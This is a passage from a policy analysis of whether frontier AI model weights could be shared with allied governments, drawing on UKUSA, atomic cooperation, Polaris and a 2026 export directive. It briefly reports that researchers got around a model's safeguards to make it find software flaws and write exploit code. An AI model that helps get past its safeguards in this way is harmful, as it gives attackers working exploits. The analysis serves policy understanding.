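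The same formula applies to the readers of a secret report, which is one reason agencies restrict who may see it. Agencies can also give a wider group a shorter version with the source removed, which lets more people read it without necessarily increasing the loss. The owner of model weights can limit the number of holders but can't send most of them a harmless summary instead.

### How well developers protect their weights

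RAND's study defines five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop.

| Level | What a system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks |
| 2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber powers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those powers |

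Much of the advice for reaching these levels is to keep fewer copies of the weights and give fewer people access to them. RAND recommends that developers keep the weights on a small number of monitored systems. From level 3, staff should work with them only through software that makes copying difficult, and from level 4 the hardware should limit how fast data can leave. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, reports 38 distinct attack methods. An ally with its own copy would have to defend its own site against all of them too.

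The leading developers have made some progress since 2024, when Belfield wrote that none had reached level 3. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most were between levels 2 and 3, with a few perhaps taking some level 4 measures and others well behind. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026), the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below it. The newspaper cited two unnamed people who knew about the reviews.

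Anthropic disputed this account, saying that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, but Anthropic has itself largely conceded that a foreign state could steal the weights. Its February report places two groups "out of scope" for its protections: state attackers with new methods, and sophisticated insiders, who include anyone with continuing access to the systems that process weights. According to Faisal, the company said in August that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet protect its models adequately against such attackers.

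An allied signals agency might well protect the weights better than their developer, since it already has the vetted staff and secure sites that companies are still trying to acquire. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported in November that OpenAI had been recruiting from the CIA. Agencies lose secrets too, as Edward Snowden's disclosures and the theft of American hacking tools showed. But it would be odd for a developer at level 3 to refuse a copy to a level 4 agency because the agency might lose it.

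Under the formula, if the owner's annual risk of theft is 10 percent and a careful ally's is 1 percent, giving the ally a copy raises the combined risk from 10 to 10.9 percent. Most of that risk comes from the owner's copy. Even perfect security on the ally's side would leave the total at 10 percent, and the ally could lower it further only by helping the owner improve its security. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not produce enough security. If that is right, agencies may have to provide this help.

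Better security also takes time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) concentrates on measures that organisations must plan years ahead, such as new buildings and specialised hardware. If an ally waited for a level 5 site before accepting a model, the model would no longer be at the frontier when it arrived, unless the ally had started building long before. Thiergart leaves open whether a model could serve users at all under level 5 conditions. If it couldn't, and sealed hardware didn't solve the problem, an ally might protect a copy for a few cleared analysts but not one that its whole government could use.

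## What did the same allies do when the thing to be shared was a lasting capability?

The United States and Britain shared some lasting capabilities but not others. In March 1946, their intelligence boards agreed to exchange codebreaking methods as well as intercepted messages. In August, the United States made it a crime to pass on most of the atomic information that Britain wanted.

### What the UKUSA Agreement covered

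The NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945) is the draft that representatives of both sides approved on 1 November 1945, four months before the signing. It covers products in one paragraph and methods and techniques in the next. "Products" is a broad term here that includes intercepted traffic, other countries' code documents and equipment, traffic analysis (working out who is communicating with whom, and when), codebreaking, translations, and information about how other countries organise their communications.

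The parties were to exchange both products and methods without restriction, but the exceptions differed. A party needed its partner's agreement to exclude a product. It could withhold a method without that agreement when its "special interests" required this, as long as it gave notice and described what it was withholding well enough to convey its importance. Drafting notes released by the U.S. Department of Defense (1945) confirm that the drafters deliberately separated products from methods.

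The partners therefore had more freedom to withhold what tends to last longer, which gives the durability objection some support from the intelligence partnership itself. But the general rule was still to share methods, and each side promised to keep its exceptions to a minimum.

The rule lasted. Kim and Perlin (2019), in *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance*, found that the main text barely changed between the original agreement and the 1955 version. Associated Press' *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* quotes a pledge to hand over material "without request and as a matter of routine". By 1985, according to an NSA review that Kim and Perlin describe, the British signals agency, GCHQ, had direct access to NSA computer systems. In 1993 NSA staff thought listing everything they shared with Britain would take too many hours, so they proposed listing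 what they did not share.

The agencies did use the exceptions. In an undated assessment, an NSA liaison officer wrote that GCHQ had lobbied to place one of its people in a particular NSA post. The NSA refused because the post would have given GCHQ insight into sensitive operations that the two agencies did not share.

Either side could end the agreement by giving notice. It would then receive no more intercepts, but its former partner would keep the methods it had learned. This was less of a risk in 1946 than it sounds, because the two countries had worked on codes together since 1941 and each already knew much of what the other knew. Each side also had reasons to stay, since a method is of limited use without intercept stations in the right places, and codebreakers need new methods when their targets change ciphers.

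### Radar in 1940 and the atomic project in 1943

Britain had already given the United States a lasting capability on much looser terms. In September 1940 a small team led by the scientist Sir Henry Tizard brought a trunk of military secrets to Washington. The most important was the cavity magnetron, a palm-sized copper device that generates short radio waves at high power. John Randall and Harry Boot had built the first high-power version at the University of Birmingham that February. The sample produced roughly 10 kilowatts at a wavelength of about 10 centimetres, around a thousand times the power of the best American device at that wavelength. Waves this short allowed an accurate radar to fit in an aircraft.

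British officials had considered trading secret for secret, and particularly wanted the Norden bombsight, which the US Navy would not release. They handed over the magnetron anyway, because Britain was expecting an invasion and needed American laboratories and factories to develop and produce the equipment. The sample was enough for American engineers to copy the magnetron. Bell Laboratories X-rayed it, found eight cavities where the drawings showed six, and built its own magnetrons to match the sample. Within months, a new laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was designing radar sets around the magnetron.

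The Germans obtained a magnetron in February 1943 from a British bomber they had shot down near Rotterdam. They copied it, but their airborne radar based on it came too late to make much difference. The leak came from using the device over enemy territory, not from the American partner losing it.

Roosevelt and Churchill set firmer terms for the atomic bomb. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), they agreed to pool their work, partly because building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would have wasted resources. They promised not to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or passing information about it to third parties.

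The rules on sharing information became stricter as the work got closer to production. Members of a joint policy committee and their immediate advisers could exchange everything. Scientists could exchange information with counterparts working on the same part of the project. The two sides could share information on the design, construction and running of large plants only under separate arrangements approved by the committee. So even in the middle of the war, Britain had no general right to learn how to produce bomb material in quantity.

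The fourth clause covered industrial and commercial advantages after the war. Because the United States was bearing most of the cost of production, Britain agreed that the American president would set the terms for them. Churchill disclaimed any interest in these advantages beyond what the president considered fair. The clause responded to American suspicions that Britain wanted atomic knowledge for its post-war industry. A company asked to share its weights with an allied government might want similar protection.

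### The refusal of 1946

Britain believed it had a promise of help after the war. In a State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Arneson quotes the note of a conversation between Roosevelt and Churchill at Hyde Park in September 1944. They wanted full collaboration on atomic energy, for military and commercial purposes, to continue after Japan's defeat unless both agreed to end it. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, signed a memorandum in favour of "full and effective cooperation".

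They soon disagreed about what that phrase meant. Britain had announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and wanted American information to help. According to an extract from Truman's account in Papers Past's *Control of Atomic Weapons*, the British held that, until the United Nations could control the technology, they should receive either atomic weapons or the data to start making their own. Talks in the joint committee broke down on 15 April 1946, six weeks after the two countries signed the UKUSA Agreement.

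Truman told Attlee that the memorandum covered only basic scientific information. He did not think it obliged the United States to supply designs for a plutonium reactor or help build and run one. Attlee replied that Britain had given up its own atomic work during the war. He also complained that the Americans were happy to cooperate on uranium supplies, where they gained, but much less willing where Britain would gain. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (1946) reports that Attlee had also urged Mackenzie King to take a strong position on the wording.

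Congress then turned this refusal into law with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, usually called the McMahon Act, which Truman signed on 1 August, 149 days after the UKUSA Agreement. It prohibited the Atomic Energy Commission from distributing material for bombs or reactors to any foreign government. It also barred exchanging information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

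The Act created a category called restricted data, which covered the manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and the use of that material for power. Anyone who passed on such data to give a foreign nation an advantage faced up to 20 years in prison. If the aim was to injure the United States, a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death. The Act made no exception for allies. International agreements could override it only if the Senate approved them as treaties or Congress approved them afterwards. The wartime promises to Britain met neither condition.

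### How much the contrast proves

The comparison is useful because so much else was the same. The two governments owned both sets of secrets, had built up both through wartime cooperation, and increasingly saw the Soviet Union as the rival in both fields. The difference was that the information Britain wanted would have let it build plants that produced plutonium for decades without further American help. A government that receives model weights and already has the chips is in a similar position.

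Codebreaking methods also last, so durability can't be the whole explanation. The bomb was enormously destructive, and the exchange would have been one-sided because the Americans had built the large plants and Britain had none. In codebreaking, both countries had a great deal to offer. The contrast therefore supports a narrower objection, that governments hesitate to share a lasting capability when it is dangerous, when the recipient can use it alone and when they expect little in return. Frontier model weights fit this description fairly well, although no model so far has done anything comparable to an atomic bomb.

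The comparison also has several weaknesses. One is that the UKUSA Agreement was a secret arrangement within the executive branch, whereas the McMahon Act went through public debate and both chambers of Congress. According to a memorandum that Kim and Perlin describe, Truman authorised the army and navy in September 1945 to continue, extend or end their collaboration with Britain as they saw fit. Congress did not vote on the agreement and might well have objected to giving a foreign power American codebreaking methods.

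Most members of Congress also did not know about the wartime promises. According to Hansard (1954), the record of British parliamentary debates, Churchill said he showed McMahon the Quebec Agreement at the British Embassy in Washington in January 1952. McMahon reportedly replied that there would have been no such Act if his committee had seen it. According to the University of Toronto Libraries' *December 1953-January 1954*, Churchill also blamed the Act on ignorance of the wartime cooperation, and hoped that an official history would persuade Congress to relax it. In another exchange in Hansard, Herbert Morrison, a Labour member of the War Cabinet, insisted that the War Cabinet had not been told about the 1943 agreement either.

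Ignorance in Congress does not explain the deadlock in April, however, because Truman and his officials knew about the promises by then and refused before the Act existed. According to Arneson, they refused partly because they did not want to help build plutonium reactors in a country as exposed as Britain would be in another war, or to damage UN talks on international control of atomic energy. They also pointed out that Article 102 of the UN Charter might require them to register, and so reveal, any new atomic agreement. This objection seems less convincing because the UKUSA partners had just promised never to reveal their agreement's existence to outsiders. Officials may have thought that Article 102 did not cover a deal between two intelligence boards, but they were evidently willing to find a way to cooperate on codes.

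A spy scandal added to the pressure on Congress. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected in September 1945, and the news broke in February 1946. When members learned that the British physicist Alan Nunn May had passed atomic information to the Soviet Union, they toughened the bill's section on information. British police arrested Nunn May on 4 March, but Britain and the United States still signed the UKUSA agreement the next day. The scandal did more damage to atomic cooperation because it involved atomic secrets, and it does not show that Washington had stopped trusting Britain with secrets in general.

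### How Britain got back in

Some atomic cooperation survived the McMahon Act because Britain still had uranium to bargain with. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, which left Britain with far more than it could use while the American programme ran short. According to Arneson, American officials reopened talks in November 1947 largely to get the British stockpile and a better share of ore from the Belgian Congo.

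The resulting understanding of January 1948 gave the United States most of the ore. It also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its right to be consulted before the Americans used the bomb. Because Britain had something scarce to offer, it received information in nine agreed areas in return despite the legal ban, though less than it wanted.

Britain had meanwhile decided to build its own bomb. It tested one in October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union, whose spies had stolen a good deal of information from the wartime project. The ban delayed Britain's bomb but didn't prevent it, and it came too late to undo the Soviet theft.

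The U.S. Congress relaxed the law in stages. *Public Law 235* (1951) let the United States share some restricted data with other nations if the president approved and Congress's atomic energy committee was informed, but it still barred sharing weapon designs. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 allowed a little more. The decisive change came in 1958, when Congress amended the law again and the United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement.

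By then Britain had successfully tested a hydrogen bomb, in November 1957. American bombers had used British bases since 1948. The Soviet Union had both atomic and hydrogen bombs, so keeping designs from Britain no longer protected an American monopoly. The Soviets had also just launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Britain had introduced stricter vetting after Klaus Fuchs, the atomic spy, confessed in 1950.

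Under the agreement, Britain received a complete reactor for its first nuclear-powered submarine and information on weapon design. British engineers adapted an American hydrogen bomb design instead of continuing with their own. A 1959 amendment extended the agreement to nuclear materials. Over the next two decades, Britain supplied about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium and received about 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads.

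The legal test from this period still applies. Under the U.S. Code, the president must find that sharing restricted data will not create an unreasonable risk, and the partner must be making "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence. To receive help designing weapons, a country must also have made substantial progress on its own atomic weapons. Congress wrote this condition with Britain in mind, and it meant that the United States would give design help only to allies that already had a bomb.

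The U.S. Code also still bans exchanging restricted data in general, with an exception for authorised cooperation. The UKUSA rule is the reverse, because the partners share everything unless someone excludes an item. Allies who wanted to share model weights would have to choose between these defaults. When a new model came out that nobody had foreseen, its owner would have to justify withholding it under the UKUSA rule, while an ally would have to wait for permission under the atomic rule.

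### Polaris and Trident

Once Britain had its own warheads, it needed a reliable way to deliver them. At the Anglo-American talks at Nassau on 19 December 1962, the British side recalled spending about £60 million on a missile called Blue Streak (National Security Archive, 1962). Britain had cancelled it, partly because a small, crowded island was a poor place for missile sites. It then planned to buy Skybolt, an American missile launched from aircraft, until Washington cancelled that too.

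At Nassau, President Kennedy agreed to sell Britain submarine-launched Polaris missiles, and the sales agreement followed in April 1963. Britain bought the missiles without warheads, and built the warheads and four submarines itself. It also paid a 5 percent surcharge on the missiles towards American development costs. The British force was to serve NATO except when the British government decided that supreme national interests were at stake. Britain had already given something important in return by letting American Polaris submarines use a base at Holy Loch in Scotland.

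Trident, which replaced Polaris in the 1990s, made Britain more dependent on the United States. Britain bought the right to 58 missiles from a shared pool, which the US Navy maintains at Kings Bay in Georgia. British submarines collect missiles there and return them for servicing. The warheads and the decision to fire are British, and the prime minister can order a launch without an American code.

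The United States cannot switch off a missile already on a British submarine, but it could stop maintaining the missile pool. A British cross-party commission estimated in 2014 that, without American support, the force would probably last for months rather than years. This resembles giving an ally a working copy of a model while keeping control of the next version and the specialised support. Unlike weights, however, missiles wear out and are hard to duplicate.

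### The exploit behind WannaCry

The closest digital case is the theft of EternalBlue, a program that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It let an attacker run commands on another machine without anyone there clicking on anything. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, publicly attributed it to the NSA, which had reportedly used it for more than five years. The public record does not show whether the NSA had shared it with GCHQ or other partners under the clause on methods.

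Microsoft issued a fix on 14 March 2017, reportedly after the NSA learned of the theft and warned the company. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April. On 12 May, attackers released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypted their files and demanded $300 to unlock them. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

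Some of the worst damage was in Britain, the NSA's closest partner. WannaCry affected at least 81 of England's 236 health service trusts, or 34 percent. Hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the health department later put the total cost at £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix 59 days earlier, but the infected organisations had not installed it or were using versions of Windows that the company no longer supported. A security researcher limited the spread within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before running. In June another attack, NotPetya, used the same exploit and caused damage that the White House put at more than $10 billion.

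EternalBlue was valuable for years while it was secret, then became a widespread danger within weeks of publication. In this respect it was more like stolen weights than a leaked report. It was much easier to steal than a frontier model, because it was small enough to email. It also depended on one flaw, so any organisation that installed one fix was safe from it, whereas no single fix protects against a stolen model that can find new flaws. Such a model could therefore do more damage than WannaCry and NotPetya did, though it might do less, since defenders can use models to find the same flaws.

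### When owners agreed to share

The cases of deliberate sharing involved very different bargains.

| Year | What the owner shared | What the owner kept or controlled | What the recipient offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Cavity magnetron | Almost nothing | Laboratories and factories |
| 1943 | Atomic research | Knowledge of large plants; post-war commercial terms | Scientists and early research |
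| 1946 | Codebreaking methods | The right to withhold a method after notice | Its own methods, intercepts and stations |
| 1958 | Weapon designs and a submarine reactor | Approval of each kind of cooperation | Its own tested weapons, plutonium and bases |
| 1963 | Polaris missiles | Warheads; supply of parts and support | Payment and a submarine base |

In every case, the recipient had something the owner wanted, even when the exchange was far from equal. Being a trusted ally was not enough, as Britain found in 1946. In return for AI model weights, an ally might offer electricity, sites for data centres, parts of the chip supply chain or skilled testers. An ally that could offer only friendship and a promise to keep the weights safe would have a weaker case.

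Owners were also more willing to share when the recipient could soon do without them. Refusing weapon designs to Britain achieved much less after 1957 than it had in 1946. But owners sometimes shared with allies that had no equivalent of their own. The United States had no comparable magnetron in 1940, and Britain could not make a missile like Polaris, but a war or an existing military commitment made the owner more willing. If Washington applied the 1958 test to frontier models, it would probably turn down most of its allies, especially those that most need the weights, because a middle power without a frontier developer has not made "substantial progress" of its own.

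Owners often reduced the risk by dividing the capability. Britain could buy Polaris without American warheads because a missile and a warhead are separate objects, and the Quebec Agreement could treat laboratory research differently from plant design. Model weights are hard to divide this way, although the owner could still hold back training methods, later versions or chips.

Political authority also affected how long the arrangements lasted. Roosevelt's secret promises to Churchill did not survive the first year of peace, while the 1958 agreement, backed by an Act of Congress, is still in force. A president could probably give an ally a model's weights more quickly through a private understanding with its prime minister, but the ally would take a considerable risk by building its defences around later versions.

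Finally, the nuclear arrangements were mostly between two countries, and membership of the Five Eyes did not give a country the same access as Britain to the most dangerous lasting capabilities. Canada had taken part in the wartime project, and Australia and New Zealand were close intelligence partners, but the United States did not give any of them weapon designs or sell them Polaris. It did not agree to share submarine reactor technology with Australia until 2021, 63 years after it agreed to share it with Britain.

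## Who may share a model that a company owns?

When the NSA intercepts a message, the US government owns the intelligence and can pass it to Britain without asking or paying any company. But the weights of the leading American models belong to the companies that trained them. To give Britain a copy of a model's weights, the government would have to buy the right to share them, persuade the company to supply Britain directly, or compel the company by law.

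Governments could avoid this problem by owning a model themselves, as they would in Belfield's joint project, but no allied government has yet trained a frontier model. They could also buy stakes in the companies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence research institute RUSI, notes that Trump and other officials have favoured taking stakes in AI developers since the US government's 2025 deal for 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. A stake of that size would not let the government copy the weights, because a company's assets belong to the company, not to its shareholders.

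### Buying the right to share

The simplest way for a government to share a company's model is by contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A licence for the American government's own use doesn't automatically cover its allies. To share the model, the government would need a contract that named the allies and specified where the weights could go and what the allies could do with them. The company might ask for a ban on commercial use, much as the Americans secured control over post-war commercial advantages in the Quebec Agreement.

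A company can also refuse the terms, and more money may not change its mind. In late 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits on military use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

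The court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. A company that sent weights to an ally would be in a similar position, but it might have to enforce its terms against a foreign government whose secret work it could not inspect. It would therefore have good reason to be choosy about which governments it supplied.

If one company refuses, a government can turn to a competitor. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). But this only works if the competitor's model is good enough for the task and the competitor will share it with the same allies.

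### Compelling a company to supply

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if the company refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the two limits.

Congress passed that Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and has to renew most of it periodically. The Act lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fulfil them before other orders. Its definition of national defence includes military and critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, so an order meant to help an ally could qualify. Britain, Canada and Australia also have arrangements that let them ask the Pentagon to prioritise their orders from American companies.

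The Defense Production Act is better suited to giving an order priority than to making a company sell something new. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic sells access to its models, not copies of their weights, so it could object on both grounds. The government could reply that the weights already exist and that cloud companies already hold copies. It could also try to use the president's broader power to allocate materials, services and facilities, which presidents have seldom used since the Korean War. No court has decided whether either power covers model weights.

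A president who tried to share a company's model without a statute allowing it would probably lose in court. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without authorization from Congress.

The government has also used the Defense Production Act in a way that nearly hurt Canada, a Five Eyes partner. In April 2020 the Trump administration invoked it to get more protective masks from 3M, and asked the company to stop exporting masks from the United States to Canada and Latin America. 3M objected publicly, and within days the two sides agreed that exports could continue.

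Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Act against Anthropic. On 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then designated it a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government, and that officials should have given the company a chance to respond first. She noted that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a threat. Her order left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers and did not settle whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to comply. According to Huamani, observers expected the government to fight the ruling, and a narrower case was still pending in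 the federal appeals court in Washington.

### What the government would have to pay

Even if a lawful order required a company to hand over its weights, the government would have to pay for them. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted to a federal agency, the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets, which are valuable because competitors don't know them. The Court reasoned that when others gain access to a trade secret, the owner loses the core of its property, even though the owner still has a copy.

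Closed weights fit this description well. If the government gave them to an ally that kept them secret, the government could argue that the company had lost little beyond the fees the ally would have paid. The company would lose much more if the weights leaked.

Compensation normally equals the property's market value on the day of the taking, but a frontier model's weights have no agreed price. Anthropic's valuation gives a rough indication of the stakes. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). If a forced transfer reduced that value by 1 percent, the loss would be $9.65 billion, about 48 times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement. A court might award much less, because the valuation also reflects Anthropic's staff, customers and future models.

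Congress could set up a scheme for taking model weights and compensating their owners, as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did for atomic technology. The Act transferred ownership of fissionable material to the new Atomic Energy Commission and revoked patents on atomic weapons, with compensation for the owners. But there were few owners then, and the government had paid for most of the work itself. Private investors have paid for most frontier AI.

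The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, so officials who receive a model for testing can't simply forward it to an ally. The executive order on frontier models that Trump signed in June 2026 also requires confidentiality and intellectual property protections for models that companies submit for government review, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

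### Investors, cloud companies and liability

A developer that wanted to help an ally would still have to consider its investors, who are financing a large expansion. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the largest cloud companies' spending on AI infrastructure at roughly $725 billion in 2026. Developers recover their share of such costs by selling access, and an ally that ran its own copy would stop paying for each query. A large one-off fee could replace that revenue, but the developer would have to set it before knowing how much the ally would use the model.

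Government work can also please investors. RUSI argues that giving the US government early access may help a developer win contracts, and that a company may gain more from being named a trusted partner than from avoiding it. Anthropic had another reason to avoid a long quarrel with Washington in mid-2026, because it had filed to go public.

Cloud companies have a stake because they also sell access to the models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would lose business if an ally moved its work to its own data centre, but one of them might gain business if the ally hired it to run the copy in the ally's country. Either way, the developer would have to check what it had promised them.

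It is also unclear who would pay if an ally's copy leaked and criminals used it to attack a hospital. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the United States has no federal statute on developers' liability for harm from AI models. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, treat AI systems as products and can make their developers strictly liable as manufacturers. The Defense Production Act protects companies from damages for complying with an order under it, but a foreign court need not honor that protection. A careful developer would ask the ally to cover such claims before handing over the model.

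### From barter to sale

Intelligence agencies seldom charge for the reports they exchange. A partner gets access by contributing something the others need, so a country with little to offer may never be admitted, even if it is rich.

A country can buy access to a company's model even if it has no intelligence the company wants. New Zealand has no intercepts that Anthropic wants, but it can pay for the model as any other customer can. In July 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and the government were continuing a programme that was due to give 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, access to Mythos. Many of these countries would have little chance of joining the Five Eyes. The European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos but could already use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

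An ally that buys access becomes a customer, with less influence than a partner. If the United States stopped sending intelligence to Australia, Australia could withhold its own reports in return, and American agencies would notice the gap. If a company cuts off a customer, the customer can stop paying, but that may matter little to a company with many other buyers. The company can also raise its prices or retire the model when the contract ends.

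Governments still barter over the conditions for a sale. In late June 2026, the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of AI equipment and critical minerals. Axios noted that the White House was restricting their access to frontier models at the time. The Europeans had given Washington something it wanted without getting the models in return, and Anthropic could not have sold them the models on its own authority.

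### The June 2026 directive

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for general use. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs an order creating a voluntary government review of frontier models |
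| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires export licences for both; Anthropic shuts them down worldwide |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 is available worldwide again |

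The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The order made no exception for Five Eyes citizens or governments, although Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The only way Anthropic could comply immediately was to disable both models for everyone, including Americans.

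According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted it to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If those results are right, blocking Fable did little to keep this particular ability from anyone.

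The administration blamed Anthropic. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had been unwilling to address the government's concerns (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, mentions another possible explanation, a claim that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company a powerful version of the model without White House permission. If the claim is true, sharing the model with a firm in an allied country contributed to Anthropic's losing the right to share it with anyone abroad.

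The exemptions of 26 June restored Mythos 5 first to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline for another five days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that when Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, he cited Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls, promised no notice, hearing or appeal, and gave customers no direct protection.

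### Whether using a model is an export

The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Commerce Department's regulations also let it tell a company privately that an export needs a licence because it might help military intelligence agencies in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often used such private notices to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

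Applying one to every foreigner in the world, or to the use of a model, was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

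Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the argument in more detail. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. A Fable user never sees the weights, but the department could argue that access makes distillation possible. The essay replies that the regulations already exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from this rule, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government, calling its authority plausible but the facts unclear.

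These doubts mostly concern hosted access. The essay accepts that giving a foreigner access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. The government would therefore have a stronger legal case for stopping a company from sending weights to an ally than it had when it stopped people from using Fable.

A court may never resolve the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers and claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion also planned to ask for an injunction. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the government could argue that the judge has nothing left to decide. There is no public report of a ruling or dismissal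 since.

### The 2025 rule on weights

The United States briefly had a published rule that dealt with weights directly. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, mainly to control exports of advanced chips. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but did not restrict open weights. It largely exempted organisations based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories, including Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, subject to conditions.

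Under the rule, a company would have known in advance that it could probably send its weights to an organisation in London, and on what conditions. The rule did not require any company to share its weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation. Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

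The withdrawal removed a restriction on companies, along with its exemption for allies. When the department decided a year later that two models were dangerous, it had no published category for them and no list of countries to treat differently, so the June letter applied equally to Canadians and Russians.

### How the White House came to choose partners

Before the directive, companies decided for themselves which outsiders could use their most capable models in cybersecurity. The executive order of 2 June had invited them to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to work with officials on choosing those partners. It explicitly did not create a licensing system.

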